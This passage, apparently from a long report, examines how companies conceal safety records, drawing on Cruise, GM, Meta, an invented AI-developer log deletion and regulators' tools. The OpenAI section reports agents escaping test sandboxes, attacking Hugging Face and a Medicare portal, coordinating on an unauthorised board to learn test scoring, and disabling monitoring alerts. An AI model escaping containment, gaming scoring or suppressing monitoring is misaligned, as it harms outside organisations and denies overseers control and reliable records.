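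Recovering pay is harder than withholding it. The SEC makes listed US companies recover some executive bonuses after the company corrects its accounts, even from executives who did nothing wrong, but that rule doesn't cover false safety reports. A developer that wants to recover pay over false safety reports has to write that power into contracts in advance. It should limit the power to proven concealment, because a vague clause could become a threat against whistleblowers, as OpenAI's exit agreements did.

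Prosecutors decide whether an individual committed a crime. The company's job in a referral is to hand over the evidence intact.

### Honest error and concealment

A company that punishes mistakes as harshly as concealment gives people a reason to hide their mistakes. Suppose an employee finds an error in a published failure rate and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that anyone else will notice. If admitting it costs one month's pay, admitting it is the better bet only if the penalty for concealment is more than five months' pay. If the company dismisses people for either, hiding the error is the better bet as long as it might go unnoticed.

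In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting scheme can usually avoid a penalty, but the scheme doesn't protect deliberate violations or crimes.

The best evidence of whether someone concealed a result deliberately or made an honest mistake is often what they did after learning the truth. A person who made an honest mistake has no reason to leave it uncorrected, but someone who meant to conceal the result may repeat the false version, move discussion off the record or delete the drafts. Carelessness can still deserve discipline, especially if repeated.

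Sanctions also have to be consistent. If a company dismisses researchers for allegedly sharing information with outsiders but only retrains a manager who destroyed test logs, staff will conclude that it cares more about leaks than about safety records.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. the morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer posted a message saying the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Staff had the full 45-second video by 6:28. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees, including some who would brief regulators, learned of the dragging before the company met with the regulators. The table follows the account in Cruise's filing.

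| Recipient | When | What Cruise conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, at a meeting | 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | No mention of the dragging; the video cut out |
| California DMV, at a meeting | 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | No mention; the DMV says the video ended at the first stop, but several Cruise staff say they played it all |
| NHTSA, by upload | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | The full video |
| NHTSA, in the one-day report | 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | No mention |
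| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, followed by a discussion of the dragging |
| NHTSA, in the ten-day report | 10 October | A statement that there were no updates |
| NHTSA, in the thirty-day report | 3 November | An account of the car "pulling the individual forward" |

California's utilities regulator said it did not have a full account until 19 October. Meanwhile, Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, although senior members of the team knew it had not.

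Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, bad coordination and "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Staff had planned to show the video without comment and wait for questions. The firm concluded that the evidence to date did not establish an intent to mislead. Its best argument was that Cruise was unlikely to have tried to hide from the DMV what it sent to NHTSA the same day.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain as simple confusion. Notes from preparation for the NHTSA meeting recorded the deputy general counsel's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". After the meeting, staff marked the question about the car's later movement as "not discussed" in their talking points. A Cruise employee who attended the DMV meeting reportedly told colleagues they were lucky that the regulator had not noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel was right that such relief doesn't prove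 there had been a plan to conceal it. But anyone who realised that a regulator had missed the dragging, and had the authority to tell it, withheld the information from then on.

The paralegal who filed the first two NHTSA reports is a good example of honest error. He said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first report. Before filing the second, he asked colleagues for updates and took a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition to mean that nothing had changed. No lawyer reviewed the second report. The lawyers who knew about the dragging and had authority over the filings had much less excuse.

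Quinn Emanuel found no order to hide the dragging from regulators, but senior leaders encouraged silence about it through their preoccupation with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise alone, when a human driver had hit the pedestrian first. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly wanted to show the media only a four-second clip of that first collision.

### Who answered at Cruise

Vogt resigned in November 2023. The next month Cruise dismissed nine senior people, including its chief operating officer, its chief legal officer and its head of government affairs. In all, 11 employees with a direct or indirect part in the briefings had left by the time Quinn Emanuel reported in January 2024. The boards made the dismissals before they had the firm's final written findings, though it had been briefing them orally.

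NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The $500,000 criminal fine followed in November, under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise must run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement. Prosecutors gave the company credit for publishing its findings, making witnesses available and ensuring that the people responsible had left. They did not charge any employees.

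Quinn Emanuel concluded that intent to mislead had not been established. Ten months later, Cruise admitted that it had intended its false report to influence the federal investigation. The two conclusions do not directly contradict each other, since Quinn Emanuel called its review unfinished and had not interviewed any regulators, and companies sometimes settle to avoid the risk of a trial. But the admission is a good reason not to treat "not established" in an internal report as clearing the company.

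The programmer Dan Luu wrote that the behaviour Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than what happens at most large ones. This is one engineer's impression, but if he is right, staff at an AI developer could follow normal industry practice and still do what a safety regulator would call concealment.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

GM's defective switch could turn off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. In 2006 the company began using a better switch but did not change the part number, so investigators who later compared cars had no sign that the switches differed. Valukas, who led GM's internal investigation, interviewed more than 230 people and searched 41 million documents. He blamed ignorance and bureaucracy and found no deliberate cover-up. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014),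 he wrote that the problem passed through "an astonishing number of committees" without an identifiable decision-maker.

GM dismissed 15 people, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product-liability lawyer. It disciplined five others, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. Barra, who had become chief executive only that January, kept her job.

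The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to a defence against criminal charges. It said he had omitted evidence that top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* added that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the dangerous switch. The group had campaigned against GM and was not neutral, but its last criticism concerns the inquiry's scope, because an inquiry that starts with the delayed recall may never reach the people whose decisions made the recall necessary.

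In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle criminal charges that it had concealed the defect from NHTSA and misled customers. This too was a deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors charged no individuals.

Senior people lost their jobs at both GM and Cruise, but at GM the dismissals stopped below the very top. One reason may be that GM's committees left nobody clearly responsible for the decision. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every accident report at Cruise, and the same rule would suit an AI developer. If a report turned out to be false, the investigator would know whom to question first.

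### Legal privilege and Meta's research

Companies often have lawyers run internal inquiries, partly because legal privilege can then keep the results secret. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers during an inquiry. The privilege protects the conversation but not the underlying facts, so a developer can't make its test logs secret by sending them to a lawyer. The company can give up the privilege without the employee's consent and tell prosecutors what the employee said.

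Legal privilege can keep an inquiry's findings from the people who should have received the original record. To reduce that risk, a developer can have engineers compile the logs, drafts and timeline into a factual file that it is ready to disclose, and have lawyers keep their advice separate.

A company can lose privilege by disclosing protected advice, or by using part of it to gain an advantage in court. Cruise gave prosecutors certain privileged documents under a limited waiver. A general public denial doesn't waive privilege. The District of Columbia argued that Meta had waived privilege over its lawyers' advice about research when a senior executive denied in 2021 that the company buries research whose implications it dislikes. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court disagreed because the executive had not revealed any specific advice. She still ordered Meta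 to produce the four disputed documents, but only because the crime-fraud exception applied.

In two of those documents, researchers passed on advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. Another document concerned a presentation researchers had planned to give Meta's executives. Legal advice may therefore affect what a company's leaders learn as well as what outsiders see.

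Two courts in California considered the same four documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice in support of Meta, describes their reasoning. The federal court had sworn statements from employees denying that they destroyed evidence, and it found that versions from before and after the advice still existed. The state court held that privilege covers advice on what to research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The brief criticizes Judge Williams for refusing to consider the employees' statements.

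These rulings are consistent with Meta's denial that it deleted or destroyed research findings. But the denial leaves open whether lawyers persuaded researchers to drop findings from later versions or not to do a study at all, since a company can do both without deleting anything.

Privilege claims that turn out to be wrong can also delay disclosure. In March 2026, plaintiffs said they would seek sanctions over more than 73,841 documents that Meta had claimed were privileged until months after the deadline for gathering evidence (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*).

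### Findings and sanctions in the invented case

In the defective version of the invented case, the handler sent the engineer's complaint to the head of testing, and the logs disappeared that Friday. Suppose an independent director reads the appendix to the quarterly report and asks why nobody opened the logs. The independent directors then hire a law firm that has never worked for the developer to investigate, and they exclude the head of testing, the manager and the compliance team.

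Engineers find a backup from the Thursday night, and a file in it matches the hash in the engineer's note. The test plan shows that the safeguards were meant to stop 95 per cent of attempts. In a message to the manager, the head of testing wrote that the logs must be gone before anyone compared them with the published report. The firm could then make these findings:

- **The engineer who deleted the logs** followed a written order and told investigators about it at the first interview. A formal correction is enough.
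- **The manager** knew the purpose of the order and then tried to find out who had complained. The company should dismiss the manager and withhold the year's bonus.
- **The head of testing** started the deletion and approved a sentence that the test results contradicted. The company should dismiss them, recover the launch bonus if the contract allows it, and refer the evidence to prosecutors.
- **The executive who approved the release** had seen the 30 per cent figure and read the published sentence, but had no part in the deletion. This executive should lose the bonus and the authority to approve releases, and should be dismissed if the evidence shows they also knew the target.
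- **The product chief** knew nothing about the logs, but had tied the whole team's pay to the launch date and refused a request for more testing time. The product chief should lose the launch bonus, and the directors should change the scheme.
- **The writer of the published report** received the false wording from the head of testing and never saw the results. No sanction is justified.
- **The compliance handler** failed to check for a conflict of interest. If that was an honest mistake, the handler needs retraining and a supervisor.

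The engineer who complained should face no penalty, and the company should confirm that in writing.

Without the message from the head of testing, the firm could still find that the deletion broke the developer's promise to keep the logs, but the order to delete them might have been a clumsy attempt to keep working attacks from getting out. Dismissal for concealment would then be hard to justify unless other evidence showed intent.

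The published report needs correcting in either case. The new version should state that the safeguards failed in 18 of 60 trials, when the target was to stop 95 per cent of attacks. It should also say that the earlier version was wrong and explain why the wording of the attacks remains secret.

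## How outside authorities make a company look again

In the invented case, the developer looked into the deleted logs only because an independent director read an appendix and asked a question. When nobody inside a company asks, regulators, legislators, courts or auditors may have to. Their tools range from nonbinding letters to court orders. OpenAI has faced several of these measures since its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it and California now disagree about whether it is still withholding answers.

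### From a letter to a monitor

The speeds in the table are rough, because a company that contests a demand in court can add months.

| Trigger | Who can start it | Speed | If the answer is false or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal question | Anyone | Days | Silence usually costs nothing; lying to a federal official can be a crime |
| Binding information request | EU AI Office, US Federal Trade Commission | Weeks | A fine in the EU; in the US, a court order, and possible prosecution for a deliberate lie |
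| Subpoena | State attorneys general, federal agencies, congressional committees | Weeks to months | A court order to comply, then contempt of court |
| Inspection or model evaluation | EU AI Office | Weeks to months | A fine for refusing access |
| Independent audit | The company, or a legislature that requires one | Usually yearly | A critical audit report; penalties only if a law provides them |
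| Lawsuit with document disclosure | Attorneys general, people the company has harmed | Months to years | The judge can impose penalties or assume that missing evidence was unfavourable |
| Settlement with an internal review or monitor | Both sides, often with a court's approval | Starts when the case ends and lasts years | The authority can revive the case or seek new penalties |

A company doesn't have to answer an informal question from an outside authority, but the question can oblige it to keep its files. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Such a demand gives the company reason to expect a lawsuit, and American courts require a company that expects one to keep the relevant evidence.

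Outside authorities often know very little about what they are asking. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the company was testing the model internally, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained. If the states based a question on that mistake, a company could truthfully answer that it released no such model, and the states would learn nothing from the answer.

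People with no legal power can take their questions to a regulator. A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine whether the OpenAI Foundation was keeping commitments it had made in an agreement with him, according to the Economic Security Project. Groups that make such requests may never learn whether they had any effect. When the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53, Bonta's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

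### What a subpoena can reach

Alabama's attorney general went further in August 2026 and ordered OpenAI to produce records under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, and its instructions anticipate most of the ways in which a record can go missing:

- If someone has altered a document, OpenAI must produce every earlier version. A copy with one extra note counts as a separate document.
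- If someone has destroyed it, OpenAI must say who did so, when, how and why.
- If it has left OpenAI's possession, OpenAI must describe it and say where it is now.
- If OpenAI claims legal privilege, it must list the document's date, author, recipients and subject, with the reason for the claim.
- If OpenAI has nothing that matches a request, it must say so.
- If it finds something later, it should add it to its answer.

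The people who compile the answer must also sign an affidavit of compliance. In the invented case, a subpoena like this would have forced the developer either to name the head of testing as responsible for destroying the logs or to have an employee risk prosecution by swearing to an answer that left this out. The engineer's note and its hash would help to expose that omission.

These instructions can't produce a test result that nobody recorded. But Alabama also asked for material about any concern that OpenAI lacked safety procedures for its evaluations. That material could show that staff had asked for a test or a monitor and not received it.

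Alabama told OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce the related documents. Investigators need the names because these employees are probably the best witnesses. But the request could harm them, since the company has to compile a list of its internal critics to comply, including people who complained only to a manager and never expected their names to go further. Investigators could ask for the complaints first and request names only for the ones that matter.

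The subpoena is also very broad. OpenAI would have to hand over "all Documents" relating to the attack and the testing that led to it, though it could ask a court to narrow the demand. It might also dispute whether Alabama's courts can enforce the subpoena against a company in San Francisco. California doesn't have this enforcement problem, since OpenAI is based there.

### Documents and model tests in Europe

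The European Commission's AI Office can demand records without first accusing a company of deceiving anyone. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The office could make binding requests from August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Each request must include its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

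If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel of scientists who advise it.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office access to a model, which is the closest thing to an inspection in the laws that cover AI developers. It does not give access to the company's offices or e-mail, so the AI Office could not use it to find out who had seen a deleted result. SB 53 gives no Californian office a comparable power.

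The powers may also be weakest over unreleased models, which outsiders know least about. The AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, so a provider could argue that the office has no right to ask about an unreleased one. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model".

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

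The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It can order companies to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect them of anything, and it can demand documents and testimony from those it does suspect. A company can refuse and force the FTC to go to court, which is one reason such inquiries are slow. Myrow noted that they can take years.

The FTC has opened an inquiry into the whole AI industry. Myrow presents it as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If Axios is right, the FTC may already have sent OpenAI questions by then, which would have given the company a reason to search its records before Hugging Face gave it one. Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident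 notices* that by October the inquiry seemed likely to escalate.

Committees of Congress can subpoena records and question executives in public, and lying to them is a crime. But the majority party controls subpoenas, so a company's exposure depends partly on elections. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have signalled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey wrote that his party would issue a great many subpoenas.

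A congressional committee can hold a company in contempt for refusing a subpoena, but it usually needs prosecutors or a court to enforce it, and it can't fine anyone for unsafe testing. A new group of House members, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. It will rely on members' contacts in industry and government, because an informal caucus has no subpoena power.

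Congress could also change what developers have to record. Lau and colleagues describe a redraft of the FRONTIER Act by Representative Lori Trahan that would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

Most of these demands follow a scandal, but a yearly audit takes place whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so it can catch a missing record that no employee has reported. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could compare the tests a developer promised in its safety framework with the results in its files, and ask about any missing results.

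But auditors usually rely on what the client shows them, and they can't subpoena the rest. A developer that deleted both a test result and the tracker entry mentioning it might well pass the audit. Auditors could reduce that risk by choosing the files themselves, interviewing the engineers who ran the tests and noting in the unredacted report every request the developer refuses. Illinois makes developers keep that report, so a regulator could find the refusals years later.

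Auditors also have an incentive to please whoever pays them. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and that certification help developers defend themselves against injury lawsuits. Supporters could argue that this would encourage companies to accept closer scrutiny than the law requires. However, if several bodies competed for the same few clients, the most lenient might get the most business. Developers would also have a stronger reason to hide bad results from the certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would at least make it harder for a careless auditor to move quietly from one client to the next.

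An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. They can see records as staff create them, which leaves managers less time to clean up the files. But the company can usually end the arrangement at any time, unless a law or contract prevents it. Staff who help the evaluator also risk being accused of sharing too much, as in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

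### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* lists the companies as OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google. They committed to "robust internal controls". The accord also covers an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

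The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it directly, so a signatory that never hired an auditor would not break the law by that alone. At Cruise and General Motors, nobody outside management checked what the company had told regulators, and directors didn't see the worst facts in time. An auditor and a responsible committee would help with both problems, though how much depends on who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor may open, and whether the committee receives the findings unedited.

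A voluntary promise can also become legally enforceable once a company advertises it. If a developer told customers that an outside auditor had reviewed its safety records when none had, the FTC or a state could pursue the developer for deception. General principles are much harder to enforce than a specific claim, because a judge would have to decide what a word like "robust" means.

Under its 2019 privacy settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and submit to regular reviews by an outside assessor, and its chief executive had to certify compliance personally. These terms resemble the accord's, but the FTC could go back to court if Facebook broke them. Similarly, prosecutors can revive the criminal charge against Cruise if it breaks its deferred prosecution agreement.

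### How the OpenAI incidents came to light

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | OpenAI agents access an Australian Medicare portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| August | Alabama issues its subpoena |
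| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government about the Medicare portal |
| Late September | OpenAI discloses unexpected contact with US government websites |
| 29 September | California serves a subpoena |
| Early October | OpenAI reports that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring |
| 16 November | California sues |

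Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and stopped it without help days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing, KQED reported. OpenAI's technical report in August said the company made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI's own monitoring had not been enough, and it started to look because another company had found the damage.

OpenAI had caught at least one other escape. The day before its announcement about Hugging Face, it disclosed that it had paused a different pre-release model after the model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. So OpenAI was willing to publish some failures before a regulator demanded them.

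The first accounts were incomplete. On 16 July, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. METR's much fuller report of 26 August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody could have learned this from the traces on Hugging Face's servers alone, because the evidence was in the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI held.

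METR could not compel any of this, so its access depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI now cites its publication of an independent report as evidence of openness, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. It is some evidence, since a company intent on hiding the attack would have been unwise to invite METR in. However, an evaluator invited to examine one incident can't say much about others.

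The later disclosures came from a wider review of what OpenAI's models had been doing. They included an incident involving a German website, the Medicare portal, and sites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. In response to California's subpoena, OpenAI said it had continued this review since the attack and had notified the organisations affected. It had disclosed the contact with the two agencies the week before, so California's subpoena can't have prompted the discovery. Alabama's August subpoena might have, because it asked for documents on any other unauthorised intrusion by OpenAI's models. Embarrassment at learning about the first attack from its victim, or ordinary caution, might also have prompted it.

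California's pressure probably mattered more for the total. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served the subpoena on 29 September and announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). By the time he sued, 48 days after serving the subpoena, OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

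Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Without a description of each case, outsiders can't tell how many involved another organisation's computers and how many ended harmlessly inside OpenAI's own network.

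### California's complaint

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other allows public officials to ask a court to end a public nuisance, something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

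SB 53 is not one of the two laws Bonta chose. It could still apply indirectly, because a practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. A case based on SB 53 alone would have been much narrower, because the attack probably didn't qualify as a critical safety incident and SB 53 mainly offers financial penalties. The laws he chose let him ask a judge to change how OpenAI works. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, he wants the court to make the company install monitoring systems, secure its testing environments and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

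The choice of laws also makes the suit harder for the federal government to block. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at state AI safety legislation, but Bonta is relying on laws that apply to any business.

The state's main deception claim is that OpenAI assured people it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant monitoring, when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The state makes both allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet proved them. No court had ruled on either claim when International Business Times UK reviewed the complaint in November.

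The complaint accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the case as being about stonewalling as well as unsafe systems.

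Myrow reported that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

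Both sides could be right about the facts, because a company can give officials many briefings and still refuse them the logs. The company chooses what to present in a briefing, and investigators can use documents to check what it left out. OpenAI may have good reasons for some redactions, since a full log of an attack could reveal unfixed weaknesses in other organisations' systems. It could address that concern by explaining each redaction and showing the original to a few officials. If it left incidents out, Bonta's accusation would be much stronger.

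A judge could decide the case without resolving this dispute. Neither of the two claims is for disobeying a subpoena, so the state could win by showing that OpenAI's testing was dangerous, without proving that the company withheld any answers. If Bonta mainly wanted the documents, he could also ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

### Whether the suit punishes openness

Pusateri also complained to the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that every major developer had found. The complaint has some merit. When KQED examined the industry in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping their test environments. Silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI doesn't show that their models never escaped. If publishing the most makes a developer the easiest to sue, others may decide to publish less.

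Bonta could reply that he is suing over the testing itself and over misleading assurances, and that OpenAI published much of what it knew only after Hugging Face had exposed the attack. On 30 September he also said his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). But that won't reassure a developer deciding whether to publish its next failure. States could make disclosure safer by asking every large developer for the same list of incidents, so that companies volunteering information don't stand out.

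Bonta's office also encouraged anyone with information relevant to the suit to get in touch, the Los Angeles Times reported. SB 53 can protect a safety researcher at OpenAI who does so.

### Slow discovery or concealment

When a company discloses an incident late, the delay includes the time it took to find out and the time it then took to tell anyone. Only the second delay can mean that the company hid what it knew. OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack on Hugging Face to trace it to its own agents, and announced this the next day. Going by those dates, most of the delay was in finding out.

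The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI's monitoring was poor. If someone understood them and let the tests continue, OpenAI knew more than it admitted when it assured people that its testing was under control. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of "knowingly" testing without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI could have known that its safeguards were weak without knowing about a particular escape.

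The Medicare portal case is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents got into the portal in June, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September, ten to fourteen weeks later. If OpenAI's wider review found the intrusion in early September, the company reported it within days, but if an engineer recognised it in June, the company withheld it from the government for more than two months. To tell which happened, an investigator needs to know when someone at OpenAI first understood what the agents had done, and when someone with authority to notify Australia learned of it.

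The models may make that date harder to find. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An alert may therefore be missing from OpenAI's files even though no employee deleted it. An investigator who finds a gap in the logs would usually suspect whoever had access to them, but here would first have to rule out the agents. OpenAI would still be responsible for what it did once it knew its agents could switch off the monitoring. A developer that left the weakness in place because it preferred not to see the results would be deliberately preventing records from being created.

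Discovery in the California case could settle much of this. Lawyers could obtain the alerts OpenAI received, records of who opened them, and any staff messages about what they meant. They could also question those people under oath. Other suits may reach similar material. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were already pursuing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company and Altman ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

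Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the California suit might lead to better safeguards and a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that the fuller account depends on the case not settling before trial. A settlement could bring better monitoring sooner, which may matter more to public safety than an exact history of the summer. But unless it also made OpenAI give an outside monitor the full list of incidents, with the date staff learned of each one, nobody outside the company could check whether it had been slow or had hidden what it knew.

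## How public bodies answer for withheld records

The regulators and attorneys general who demand records from AI developers also hold records of their own, which the public can request. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) makes disclosure the default, so a requester who suspects suppression can point to a clear duty to disclose. Congress also created a procedure with strict terms for disciplining the official responsible, but courts almost never trigger it.

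### The referral to the Special Counsel

The disciplinary provision is 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(4)(F). As quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *America First Legal Foundation v. Henry J. Kerner* (2023), it applies only when a court has done three things:

1. ordered the agency to produce records that it improperly withheld;
2. made the government pay the requester's legal costs;
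3. found in writing that the circumstances "raise questions whether agency personnel acted arbitrarily or capriciously".

The Special Counsel must then promptly open a proceeding to decide whether the person mainly responsible deserves discipline. This official heads the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that investigates misconduct in the civil service, and is not one of the special counsels the Justice Department appoints for criminal inquiries. After investigating, the Special Counsel sends findings to the employee and the employee's agency, which must take the corrective action the Special Counsel recommends.

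The employee's own managers therefore don't decide whether to investigate or what the outcome should be. The threshold looks low, because a judge only has to find that the circumstances raise questions, not that anyone acted in bad faith.

Yet the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no court order since fiscal year 2008 that required such a proceeding. According to GAO's *Freedom of Information Act* (2018), requesters asked for a proceeding in six cases between fiscal years 2013 and 2016. The courts refused every time because not all three conditions were met.

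The Justice Department must notify the Special Counsel when a court makes the written finding. It had no findings to report in 2024, when requesters filed 889 FOIA suits, according to the department's *2024 Freedom of Information Act Litigation and Compliance Report* (2025). Neither count covers 2019 to 2023 or the period since 2024, so a court may have made an isolated finding in those years.

### Why the three conditions rarely coincide

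An agency can prevent the first two conditions from being met by conceding before the judge rules. In the Department of Justice's list of FOIA decisions from 2024, many suits end with both sides agreeing to dismiss the case. In one, the government paid two branches of the American Civil Liberties Union a total of $188,302, which didn't count as an award of costs because the court had not ordered it. The requester's lawyers have little reason to refuse a settlement, since their client usually wants the documents more than it wants an official disciplined.

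A large award of legal fees isn't enough to trigger a referral to the Special Counsel either. In one case on the same list, a court ordered the Forest Service to pay $208,462 in legal fees, but the referral column is marked "No".

The written finding is the hardest condition to meet. In *Hernandez v. U.S. Customs & Border Protection Agency* (2012), a judge in Louisiana awarded the requester $51,526.60 and called the agency's initial failure to respond "unreasonable". According to the Department of Justice's *Referral to Special Counsel*, the judge still declined to make the finding because the agency's conduct as a whole was not arbitrary and capricious. By that account, the judge considered whether staff had acted arbitrarily, but the statute requires only that the circumstances raise questions about whether they did. The agency's initial failure to respond might well have met that lower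 test.

Another judge refused the finding that year in a suit by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports whistleblowers in government. PEER complained that the agency had at first denied that a document existed. PEER would not have obtained the finding anyway, because the agency won the case. The judge also remarked that the agency had shown no hostility and had handled PEER's request exactly as it handled other people's, though equal treatment is a poor defence if an agency wrongly withholds records from everyone.

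Judges may also hesitate to make the finding because the employee is not a party to the suit and can't answer the accusation first. That is a fair concern, although the finding only opens an inquiry in which the employee can respond.

### America First Legal's suit

America First Legal, a conservative legal group, tried to get around the three conditions in 2022. It had asked the Justice Department's Civil Division for e-mails between the division's staff and one outside lawyer. According to the group's *Complaint* (2022), officials replied that they would need each employee's permission to search his or her e-mail. An attached record of a phone call describes this as a courtesy to protect private information. If the account is accurate, the employees with the most to hide could have blocked searches of their own e-mail. The Special Counsel's lawyers later denied that any such policy existed,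 and the department began producing the e-mails.

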